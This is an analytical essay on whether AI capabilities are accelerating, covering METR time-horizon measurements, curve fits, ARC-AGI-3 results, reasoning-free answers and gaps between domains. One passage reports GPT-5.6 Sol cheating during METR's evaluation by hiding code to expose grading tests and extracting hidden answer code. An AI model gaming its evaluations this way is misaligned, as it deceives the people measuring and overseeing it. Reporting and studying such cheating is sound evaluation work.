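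### Where the measurements give out

METR's test is running out of hard tasks. METR counts only 31 tasks in the current suite that take a person eight hours or more, and has measured human times for just five of them. No task is longer than 30 hours. Since May 2026, METR has warned that any horizon above 16 hours is unreliable. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

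The human times are also imprecise. METR calculates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of four. Because of these errors, the tasks listed as longest are disproportionately ones whose length was overestimated, which makes the best models look better than they are. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25 to 40%, but METR cannot rule out a reduction anywhere from 0 to 60%.

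Near the ceiling of the task suite, small details can change a model's measured horizon by hours. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's result as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical results were better than the real ones. This happens because failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. In another check, METR removed the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite. The horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks.

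These errors matter little for the long-run trend, because an error of a factor of two is only one doubling, and the horizon doubled almost six times between GPT-4 and GPT-5. They matter much more for judging whether the doubling time has been shrinking lately, because that depends on the most recent models, whose horizons are the least certain.

Cheating adds a further problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests that would grade its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depends almost entirely on how one scores such attempts:

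| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings. Counting cheating as failure probably understates what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It used benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Because that judgement relies partly on the trend, Sol is not independent evidence for the trend.

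## Which curve fits the capability data

Since GPT-4, AI capability has risen far more than measurement error could explain. It is harder to tell whether the growth rate has changed and, if so, whether it changed once or keeps changing. Acceleration in the strong sense would require the rate to keep rising.

### The two series since GPT-4

In the table of 50% time horizons, the last column gives the average doubling time since the model in the row above.

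| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 27 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | not measurable |

METR made all the measurements, and the rounded figure for o1 comes from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Epoch AI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) follow a similar trend, although they can shift by about a point between editions.

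| Model | Release | ECI | Points per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | 3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 | 27 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 15 |

Both series rise slowly until mid-2024, jump with the first reasoning models and then climb much faster than before, at a fairly steady pace. That pace is roughly the same in both. Five ECI points correspond to about one doubling of the time horizon, so 15 points a year means a doubling every four months. Neither table includes the latest models. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI had released version 6.2 of Astra by late November 2026, and Google's Gemini Neon was also out.

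METR estimates doubling times by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. The result depends on where the line starts and on which set of tasks METR used:

| Models included | Old task suite (days) | New task suite (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The doubling time is shorter for periods that start later, which could mean that it keeps shrinking, but a single switch from slow to fast growth would produce the same pattern. Each period contains the ones below it, so the later a period starts, the less of the slow growth it includes. The first table shows no further shrinkage after 2024. Dror Poleg's chart, which uses METR's results up to April 2026, gives a doubling time of 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023, so the models of early 2026 barely changed the estimates.

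The new task suite accounts for part of the apparent speed-up. When METR replaced the old suite in January 2026, the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. This made the trend line steeper and shortened the doubling time since 2024 by about a fifth. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The choice of suite affects the exact rate, but the old suite also showed much faster growth after 2024.

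The most recent measurement is METR's November 2026 update, in which Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

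This reading is a rare test of forecasts people could have made in advance. Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a corrected horizon of 4.9 hours, and Astra came out about 280 days later. Astra's horizon should have been about 13 hours at the long-run doubling time of 196 days, about 22 hours at 131 days, and about 44 hours at 89 days. A working week is about 40 hours, so the fastest of METR's January rates came closest. The comparison is rough, because the new figure is second-hand and comes from another change of suite. But even an error as large as GPT-5's 55% shift would leave the long-run trend far too low.

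Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, published a forecast of this kind in January 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), she recalls that the long-run trend implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She chose a median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and gave only a 20% chance to anything above about 40 hours. Within two months, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, though she did not take that number literally because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee warned in April that, because of this uncertainty, the acceleration of the preceding months might be a statistical artefact. When Mythos Preview's result caused alarm in May, Marcus pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model was not far off the ECI's trend.

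### Eight curves tested on later models

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most careful test of whether growth sped up. It uses four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, and a measure from WeirdML, a programming benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

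The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. They used the logarithm of the time horizon, so each curve fitted to it describes faster growth in task length than its name suggests.

| Curve | Formula for the score y at time t | What it means for task length |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant doubling time |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | A jump, then a new constant doubling time |
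| Broken line | Straight line with at most one bend | At most one change of doubling time |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Doubling time shrinks slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct^2 | Growth rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + s)^p, with p above 1 | Doubling time shrinks, faster for larger p |
| Exponential | a + b · e^(ct) | Double-exponential growth |
| Hyperbolic | a + b / (T − t) | Finite-time singularity at T |

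A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a simple one, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. For the ECI, the researchers fitted all eight curves to models released up to June 2024 and measured each curve's prediction error on models released in the next six months. They repeated this process, adding one model at a time, up to the latest release. They also prepared the data in four different ways, such as using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases, and checked whether leaving out a single model would change which curve predicted best.

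From 2023 onwards, progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index clearly sped up rather than following a single straight line. The reasoning split predicted these three measures best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as other models, so the time horizon's doubling time fell to between a third and a half of its earlier value. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the break in the ECI's trend to April 2024, with growth almost twice as fast afterwards.

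WeirdML showed no speed-up, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks of this kind. It also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. Epoch AI calculated the WeirdML index with much the same item response formula as the mathematics index, so the formula alone doesn't create acceleration. But the three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence that AI in general sped up.

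The reasoning split supports Kurzweil less than the word "acceleration" suggests, because the doubling time is constant again after a single break. However, Epoch AI found that several curves with continuing acceleration performed nearly as well on individual measures, so it could not settle on a growth rate. The split also benefits from hindsight, since its designers knew that reasoning models had arrived in 2024. A forecaster early that year could not have known when the jump would come or how large it would be.

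The timing does not prove that reasoning caused the speed-up. Epoch AI notes that developers made several changes within a few months, so the split between reasoning models and other models reflects all of those changes together.

### An S-curve with its inflection in 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, challenged the exponential from the other direction. They took the 15 record-setting models in METR's old data, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted an S-curve:

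h = γ · σ(δ1 · d + δ2)

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling and σ is the logistic function from METR's formula. The fit sets γ, δ1 and δ2. The best fit had its inflection on 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint appeared. METR had found an inflection only in the distant future and saw no sign of a slowdown. Ge and colleagues concluded that a plateau was at least plausible, but stressed that they weren't offering a rigorous forecast.

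A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection, which this fit places in early June 2025. On the old task suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July, so the curve was at roughly 100 minutes in early June. That implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

METR measured Opus 4.5 on the same older suite, but measured later models only on newer suites. Dividing the later models' horizons by 1.55, the largest upward shift METR reported for the January change, allows generously for the difference.

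| Model | Measured horizon (minutes) | Adjusted to the old suite | Multiple of the 200-minute ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 289 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 | 464 | 2.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 960 | at least 619 | at least 3.1 |

No single row is decisive. Opus 4.5's confidence interval on the old suite reaches down to 110 minutes, and the lower end of Opus 4.6's interval, after the same adjustment, is right at the ceiling. But three successive models exceeded the ceiling by growing margins, and GPT-6 Astra's working week would be about eight times the ceiling after adjustment, so the simple S-curve has failed. METR had published its result for Opus 4.5 seven weeks before the preprint's date, but the data set Ge and colleagues used ended with the previous model.

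The inflection came out so early largely because Ge and colleagues fitted the curve to minutes instead of logarithms. A fitting program typically minimises the sum of squared errors. If a curve misses GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, by 10%, the error is about 17 minutes, or 299 when squared. If it is wrong about GPT-4 by a factor of ten, predicting about half a minute instead of 5.4, the error is less than 5 minutes, or 24 when squared. The 10% error therefore counts almost 13 times as much as the tenfold error, whereas in a fit to logarithms the tenfold error would count nearly 600 times as much as the 10% one.

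A fit in minutes depends almost entirely on the last few models and treats the first five years as a flat line near zero. The recent models rose by similar numbers of minutes per month, which looks like the straight middle of an S-curve. Fitting in minutes is legitimate for predicting minutes as accurately as possible, but it discards most of the evidence on whether growth has been exponential, meaning by a constant proportion in each period.

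Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential, or typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. But measuring error in minutes puts the exponential at a disadvantage, because METR fitted it to logarithms. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They also tested every curve on the same models they had used to fit it.

METR has a different reason to distrust logistic fits. Small differences in early data can produce very different ceilings. The data Ge and colleagues used therefore cannot establish a ceiling of three hours or rule out one of three weeks or three years.

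### How stacked S-curves imitate an exponential

Ge and colleagues' second model is more interesting. It multiplies the capability of the basic language model by a factor for reasoning:

h = γ1 · b · (1 + γ2 · r)

The base capability b and the reasoning capability r each follow an S-curve, and r counts only for reasoning models. The fit puts the inflection point of b at 21 November 2024 and that of r at 6 June 2026. The resulting curve stays close to METR's old exponential until about July 2026, then levels off unless there is another breakthrough.

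This model's forecasts have also been too low so far. If the old suite's trend had continued from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at one doubling every 196 days, it would have reached about 6.4 hours in early July 2026. Opus 4.6 passed that level in February, even with its horizon cut to 7.7 hours to allow for the change of suite. Because r can at most double after the model's inflection point, the model also allows little more than another doubling. Astra's horizon of a working week seems to exceed that limit, though the figure is too rough to be sure.

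The idea behind the model does not depend on these dates. Suppose each new AI method eventually multiplies capability by ten, following an S-curve with most of the gain coming within about two years, and a new method reaches its midpoint every two years. (On a logarithmic scale, each method adds σ((t − m)/0.5), where m is its midpoint and t is in years.) Capability then grows by a factor of 2.7 to 3.7 a year, averaging 3.2, and stays within about 5% of an exponential. METR's confidence intervals are far wider than that, so nobody could see the separate S-curves in its data.

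If no method follows the latest one, capability is still growing 3.4-fold a year at that method's midpoint, compared with 3.7-fold if a successor were coming. Growth falls to 1.6-fold a year one year later, and to about 8% a year after two years. The curve would have given a forecaster almost no warning of this slowdown. It was a smooth exponential because new methods had arrived regularly, which gave no information about whether another would follow.

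Stacked S-curves can produce other shapes too. The total grows superexponentially if new methods arrive at shorter and shorter intervals, and it jumps and then returns to its former pace if one method is unusually powerful. Ge and colleagues prove a theorem for a stack whose methods all start growing at once but level off one after another. With k methods, growth starts at k times the rate of a single method and slows in steps, falling by roughly one method's rate each time a method passes its inflection point. Each new breakthrough therefore has to make up for older methods that are levelling off.

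Kurzweil's chain of S-curves works in much the same way, except that he expects a successor each time, while Ge and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees one. The time-horizon series is compatible with both positions. The reasoning models of 2024 were a successor that arrived in time, but they are only one example.

### Four shapes and an undetermined date

A statistical reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tested how well the data determine the shape of the curve. METR first estimates each model's horizon and then draws a line through the results. The reanalysis estimates the models' abilities, the difficulty of each task and the path of ability over time together. It also allows two tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, which METR's formula doesn't.

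The analysis used a Bayesian method, which starts from a range of plausible values (the prior) and updates it with the data to give a new range (the posterior). Four paths for ability fitted about equally well: a straight line, which means exponential growth in task length; a quadratic; a power law; and an S-curve with a ceiling. Their scores for predicting task results left out of the fit differed by at most about six points, too little to choose between them. The straight line gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1.

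The four paths agree about the past but lead to very different futures:

| Path of ability | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

(The dates are averages for a 50% success rate. The 125-year threshold comes from a forecast of when AI could take over programming.)

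The paper also fits a formula with a finite-time singularity to METR's data and estimates the singularity's date. The posterior for the date hardly differs from the prior, so anyone who fits this formula to these data will get back roughly the date they assumed.

A curve with a singularity in 2030 and a curve with none are practically indistinguishable in the existing data. From GPT-4o to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about seven times in 21 months, or once every three months. If instead the first doubling took 3.5 months and each later one took 5% less time than the last, seven doublings would still take 21 months, but infinitely many would fit into the following four years, so the horizon would become infinite in early 2030. Halfway through the 21 months, this curve would differ from the steady exponential by only about 20%. METR's confidence interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out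 around then, runs from 32 to 106 minutes.

METR staff welcomed the reanalysis but disputed parts of it. One pointed out that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a straight line and a power law with an exponent slightly above one would fit the whole period best. The author then repeated the analysis with all the models. The curves' scores were even closer together, but including the models before Claude 3.5 Sonnet added a visible kink that was hard to fit with a single smooth curve. The author did not fit a broken line, the shape that did best in Epoch AI's test.

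The other dispute concerned the 80% time horizon. The author argued that METR's figures were about ten times too high, because METR estimated success on a task of typical difficulty for its length. The success rate on a randomly chosen task of that length would be lower, because some tasks are unusually hard. For the newest model then in the data, apparently Opus 4.5, the reanalysis gave about 110 minutes for a typical task and 5 minutes for a random one, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. METR staff replied that their method is closer to picking a random task, because the fitted curve already includes all the easy and hard tasks of each length. The author conceded that the original description of METR's method was wrong, but did not accept that the method measures success on random tasks.

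A statistician who works with METR added that his own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons twice as high as METR's for the latest models. He thought the reanalysis had mixed tasks that people had completed with tasks whose length METR had only estimated. Errors in the estimates then look like differences in difficulty and push the 80% horizon down. The disagreement matters a lot for judging what a model can do reliably, but less for the shape of the curve, since multiplying every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged.

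### A test for superexponential growth without AI data

*Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) proposes a way to detect superexponential acceleration in AI capabilities. It defines a "jolt" as a positive third derivative of capability, which means that the acceleration is itself increasing.

Orban tested his detector on simulated data. With little noise, it found 95% of the real jolts and raised a false alarm in 5% of the series without one. With a lot of noise, it found 85% of the jolts and raised a false alarm in 15% of the series without one. If one series in ten contained a real jolt, more than half of the detector's alarms at the higher noise level would be false. Orban says a test on real AI benchmarks must wait for suitable data. The paper therefore presents a hypothesis and a tool, but no evidence that AI capability has grown superexponentially.

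A more basic problem is that the definition, a positive third derivative, counts both steady exponential growth and the early part of an S-curve as superexponential. A plain exponential, e^(kt), has the third derivative k^3 · e^(kt), which is positive whenever k is. A logistic curve's third derivative is also positive until the curve reaches about 21% of its ceiling. Orban notes that shrinking doubling times require more than a positive third derivative, but his criterion omits the extra condition.

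A second quantity in the paper would work better. It is the third derivative times capability, divided by the product of the first two derivatives. It equals 1 for any exponential, 3 for the hyperbolic curve 1/(T − t), and less than 1 for the early part of a logistic curve. A detector that looked for values above 1 would at least separate these three cases. But it would still need a third derivative, and METR's data are too noisy even to show how the doubling time has changed from one year to the next.

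### A possible second break in 2026

A second consecutive rise in the growth rate, in 2026, would considerably strengthen the case for acceleration in the strong sense. Evidence on whether this happened comes mainly from inside the companies. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). On Anthropic's own benchmark index, the speed-up was 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

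The baseline for this comparison already includes the first year of reasoning models, so the 2024 break cannot explain the whole increase. But METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. It also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

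OpenAI reports a much smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the company's research, gives a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI. Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, which could easily come from the difference between the two versions of the index.

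The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could still fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same growth rate before and after it. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold and, in his view, ruled out that reading. This argument works only if the analysts date all the models consistently. Using public release dates for older models and earlier, internal dates for the newest ones would make the end of the curve look too steep.

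The public time horizons show no second break so far. METR's doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, and a 1.9-fold speed-up would cut it to about 47. At that rate, the best public models would have gone from Opus 4.5's 4.9 hours to about 320 hours by the time OpenAI released Astra. METR reportedly found a time horizon of one working week, an eighth of that. Anthropic's unreleased models may be well ahead of the public ones, its speed-up may be too recent to have reached public models, or its index may have risen faster than the underlying ability.

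## Jumps, and gaps between kinds of task

An index that combines dozens of benchmarks can rise smoothly while the individual abilities it measures improve in jumps. Frequent jumps would make AI hard to forecast even if the index stayed on trend, and a large enough jump could bring drastic change with no earlier sign in the trend.

### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the previous rate of progress. It calls a jump of at least ten years a discontinuity, and one of at least a hundred years a large discontinuity. Over roughly a thousand years, the best explosives went from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power, which is one doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, another 11 doublings. At the old pace, those doublings would have taken about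 5,600 years, close to the 6,000 that Grace (2015) gives.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports results for 38 trends. Ten events produced large jumps that clearly broke with the earlier trend, among them the first transatlantic telegraph, the first intercontinental missile and a new class of superconductors. On average, large jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend. The share is probably lower for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps. Neither of the two AI trends had a large jump. Chess programs improved so evenly that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out on the chart. AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in a short series of image-recognition results.

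Some jumps came from gradual progress on a different quantity. Aeroplanes got faster year by year, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until their range reached about 1,600 miles. When Alcock and Brown flew across in 1919, at around four times the speed of the fastest liner, the record rose all at once to reflect years of gradual gains. Anyone who tracked the range and speed of planes could have anticipated the jump.

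Jumps also tend to come with a new growth rate. Fifteen of the trends changed growth rate sharply at least once, and in fourteen of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but AI followed the same pattern in 2024, when reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved faster.

One of the trends, the size of British warships, followed a roughly hyperbolic curve that would have reached a singularity, with infinite size, in the late 1860s. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if we extend the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if we extend it as a hyperbola. The size of a jump therefore depends on the assumed curve. It then took about forty years for anyone to build a larger ship, so a hyperbola that had fitted well for decades failed to predict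 what came next.

Measuring jumps in years also makes them look small when a field is already moving fast. METR's time horizon doubled every 196 days over the long run. At that rate, a jump as large as the one from chemical to nuclear explosives would count as only six years of progress.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

Researchers concerned about AI risk have long disagreed about whether to expect such a jump. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety. Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, with each invention making others possible. In 2021 Yudkowsky took up the question again with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, starting from an essay by Christiano. According to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*,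 Christiano expects progress without sharp breaks, while Yudkowsky expects something like a phase transition around human level.

Christiano argues that if an ability is valuable, many groups will compete to build it, so somebody will build a system that does the job passably before anyone builds one that does it superbly. The passable system will already change the economy. He therefore expects world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a four-year doubling would be far faster than any growth on record, so a change that is "gradual" in this sense would still be fast and might not be safe.

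Yudkowsky puts more weight on thresholds and on insights that most people in a field have missed. A pile of uranium does little until it reaches critical mass. Human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build rockets. On this view, systems just short of the threshold may have little economic effect, so people may get little warning.

Jumps are therefore less likely in quantities that people are already working hard to improve, because the easy gains have mostly gone. Grace found an average of 4.6 discontinuities in trends for single product features, such as the size of a ship, and 0.7 in all other trends. This suggests that particular AI skills are more likely to jump than AI's overall economic value, in which case each man would be partly right.

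Christiano and Yudkowsky also found a bet, on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-level scores. This result favours Yudkowsky by only about two to one, since neither man thought it likely.

### The ARC-AGI results

The ARC-AGI benchmarks test whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules instead of recalling familiar ones. They come from ARC Prize, a foundation that the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded. On the second version, the best score rose from about 3% to over 90% in roughly 14 months. The third, released in March 2026, is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover the controls and the goal. The best model scored 0.5% at launch. Less than six months later,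 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes as part of a "step-function change" in what leading models can do.

The jump looks less sudden on the scale used for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which converts a score s to ln(s / (1 − s)) if the benchmark's slope is 1.

| OpenAI model | ARC-AGI-3 score | ln(s / (1 − s)) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | −5.5 |
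| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | −2.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.5 |

The score rose by 7 points and then by 55, but each step is 3 units on the converted scale. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the formula was not designed for a score that depends on how few moves a player needs. Still, the results are what we would expect if ability rose by equal amounts and the test was sensitive only in the middle of its range. Two steps of this size would take a score from 5% to 95%, so a test like this is useful for only about two generations of models.

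The supporting software, or harness, matters almost as much as the model. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model writes down. A second one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the older parts of a long session. With the second harness, Astra scored 99.9%, or 96.7% with its reasoning setting at "none". OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that a similar change raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

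Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores came from different harnesses, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. Better harness software can produce a jump on a chart without any change in the model. It can also show that a model's earlier score was too low, in which case part of the jump is an ability the model already had but nobody had measured properly.

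ARC Prize also reports that with the second harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had thought that AI systems might need many more moves than people, even in games they could solve. It doesn't call Astra human-level AI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

### Answers without written reasoning

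Models can also answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning. Safety researchers track this ability because they can read a model's written reasoning but have no comparable way to follow reasoning it doesn't write down. *Think Fast* used data up to April 2026 to forecast the 50% time horizon for such answers. Its median forecast was that the horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that Astra's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a plausible range of 8 minutes to an hour. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes for mathematics alone.

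These numbers are rough because Astra answered at least 98% of questions correctly on ten of the 37 benchmarks, which left too few failures to show the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%. An ordinary fit to the short-answer tasks put that length at 2.5 hours. The estimate fell to 19 minutes when the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail every one. Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had mastered gave 9 minutes.

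All three estimates are above seven minutes, so the forecast was probably too cautious by more than a year. But GPT-5.5's earlier horizon of 3 minutes had a confidence interval from under 1 minute to 62, which makes the size of the increase very uncertain. The researchers also used a new prompt for Astra, although they doubt that it affected the comparison much. The plain accuracy figures need no assumptions about imaginary tasks:

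| Task, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 28% | 92% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 64% | 89% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Arithmetic | 100% | 100% |
| Spotting sabotaged training data (36 cases) | 66% | 53% |

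Across all 37 benchmarks, the average gain was 19.5 percentage points and the median was 12. No one could have predicted from the average alone that one kind of puzzle would go from rarely solved to almost always solved while sudoku scores barely changed.

### Gaps between domains

In 2025 METR applied its time-horizon method to other fields, including science questions, video, computer use and driving. It found exponential growth in most of them, with Tesla's driver-assistance software among the slowest to improve. The horizons themselves differed much more between fields than their growth rates did. Computer-use horizons, for example, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, a gap of five to seven doublings. If both horizons double every four months, computer use is about two years behind. The gap may be closing, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0,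 a test of computer use, in roughly half the time per task that Sol took to score 65.7%.

In cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute found in May 2026 that the newest models were ahead of the earlier trend. Cybersecurity tasks, like proofs, give clear feedback, such as when software breaks or a password works. AI is less advanced at physical work. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, a Google DeepMind system sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, which is impressive for a robot but still means one failure in every 25 attempts.

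The sharpest contrast is between results that a computer can check and results that people have to judge. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, independent mathematicians had verified it with several checking programs by the next day.

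In the same month, a physicist proposed a quantum theory of gravity developed with GPT-6 Astra. No program can check whether the theory describes nature, and Inc. Russia reports that physicists are still debating it. Experiments in physics, chemistry and biology also take time that AI cannot simply remove.

Even in mathematics, checking a proof is easier than understanding it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version came to more than 250,000 pages, which he called unreadable. The mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł objected that the proof does not answer the question "why?". Reinforcement learning needs a grader, so abilities that can be graded easily and reliably can improve quickly while others lag. But easy checking cannot fully explain which abilities speed up, because WeirdML,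 the one measure on which Epoch AI found no speed-up, is also scored automatically.

### What the critics say is missing

Yann LeCun responded to the Riemann proof in a post quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). He noted that no car can yet drive itself everywhere and in all conditions, although most teenagers learn to drive in about 20 hours, and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". Others replied that a 17-year-old starts with 17 years of experience, and that driverless taxis already carry passengers. LeCun is right that there is a gap between mathematical and physical tasks, and it is good evidence against claims that AI has overtaken people at everything, but it doesn't show that the gap will last.

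His 2023 argument that errors doom long answers has held up less well. Even in a proof of 17 million lines, mistakes need not accumulate, because the checking program rejects invalid steps. The argument still applies where nothing catches the mistakes.

In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, Gary Marcus named made-up facts and faulty reasoning as persistent weaknesses of language models. His doubt that reasoning models would do as well outside coding and mathematics now looks too broad. Without written reasoning, Astra beat GPT-5.5 by 25 points on science questions and by 21 on language puzzles. All of these questions have definite answers, however, so the results don't rule out a narrower version of his claim, that reasoning models do less well on tasks whose answers can't be checked.

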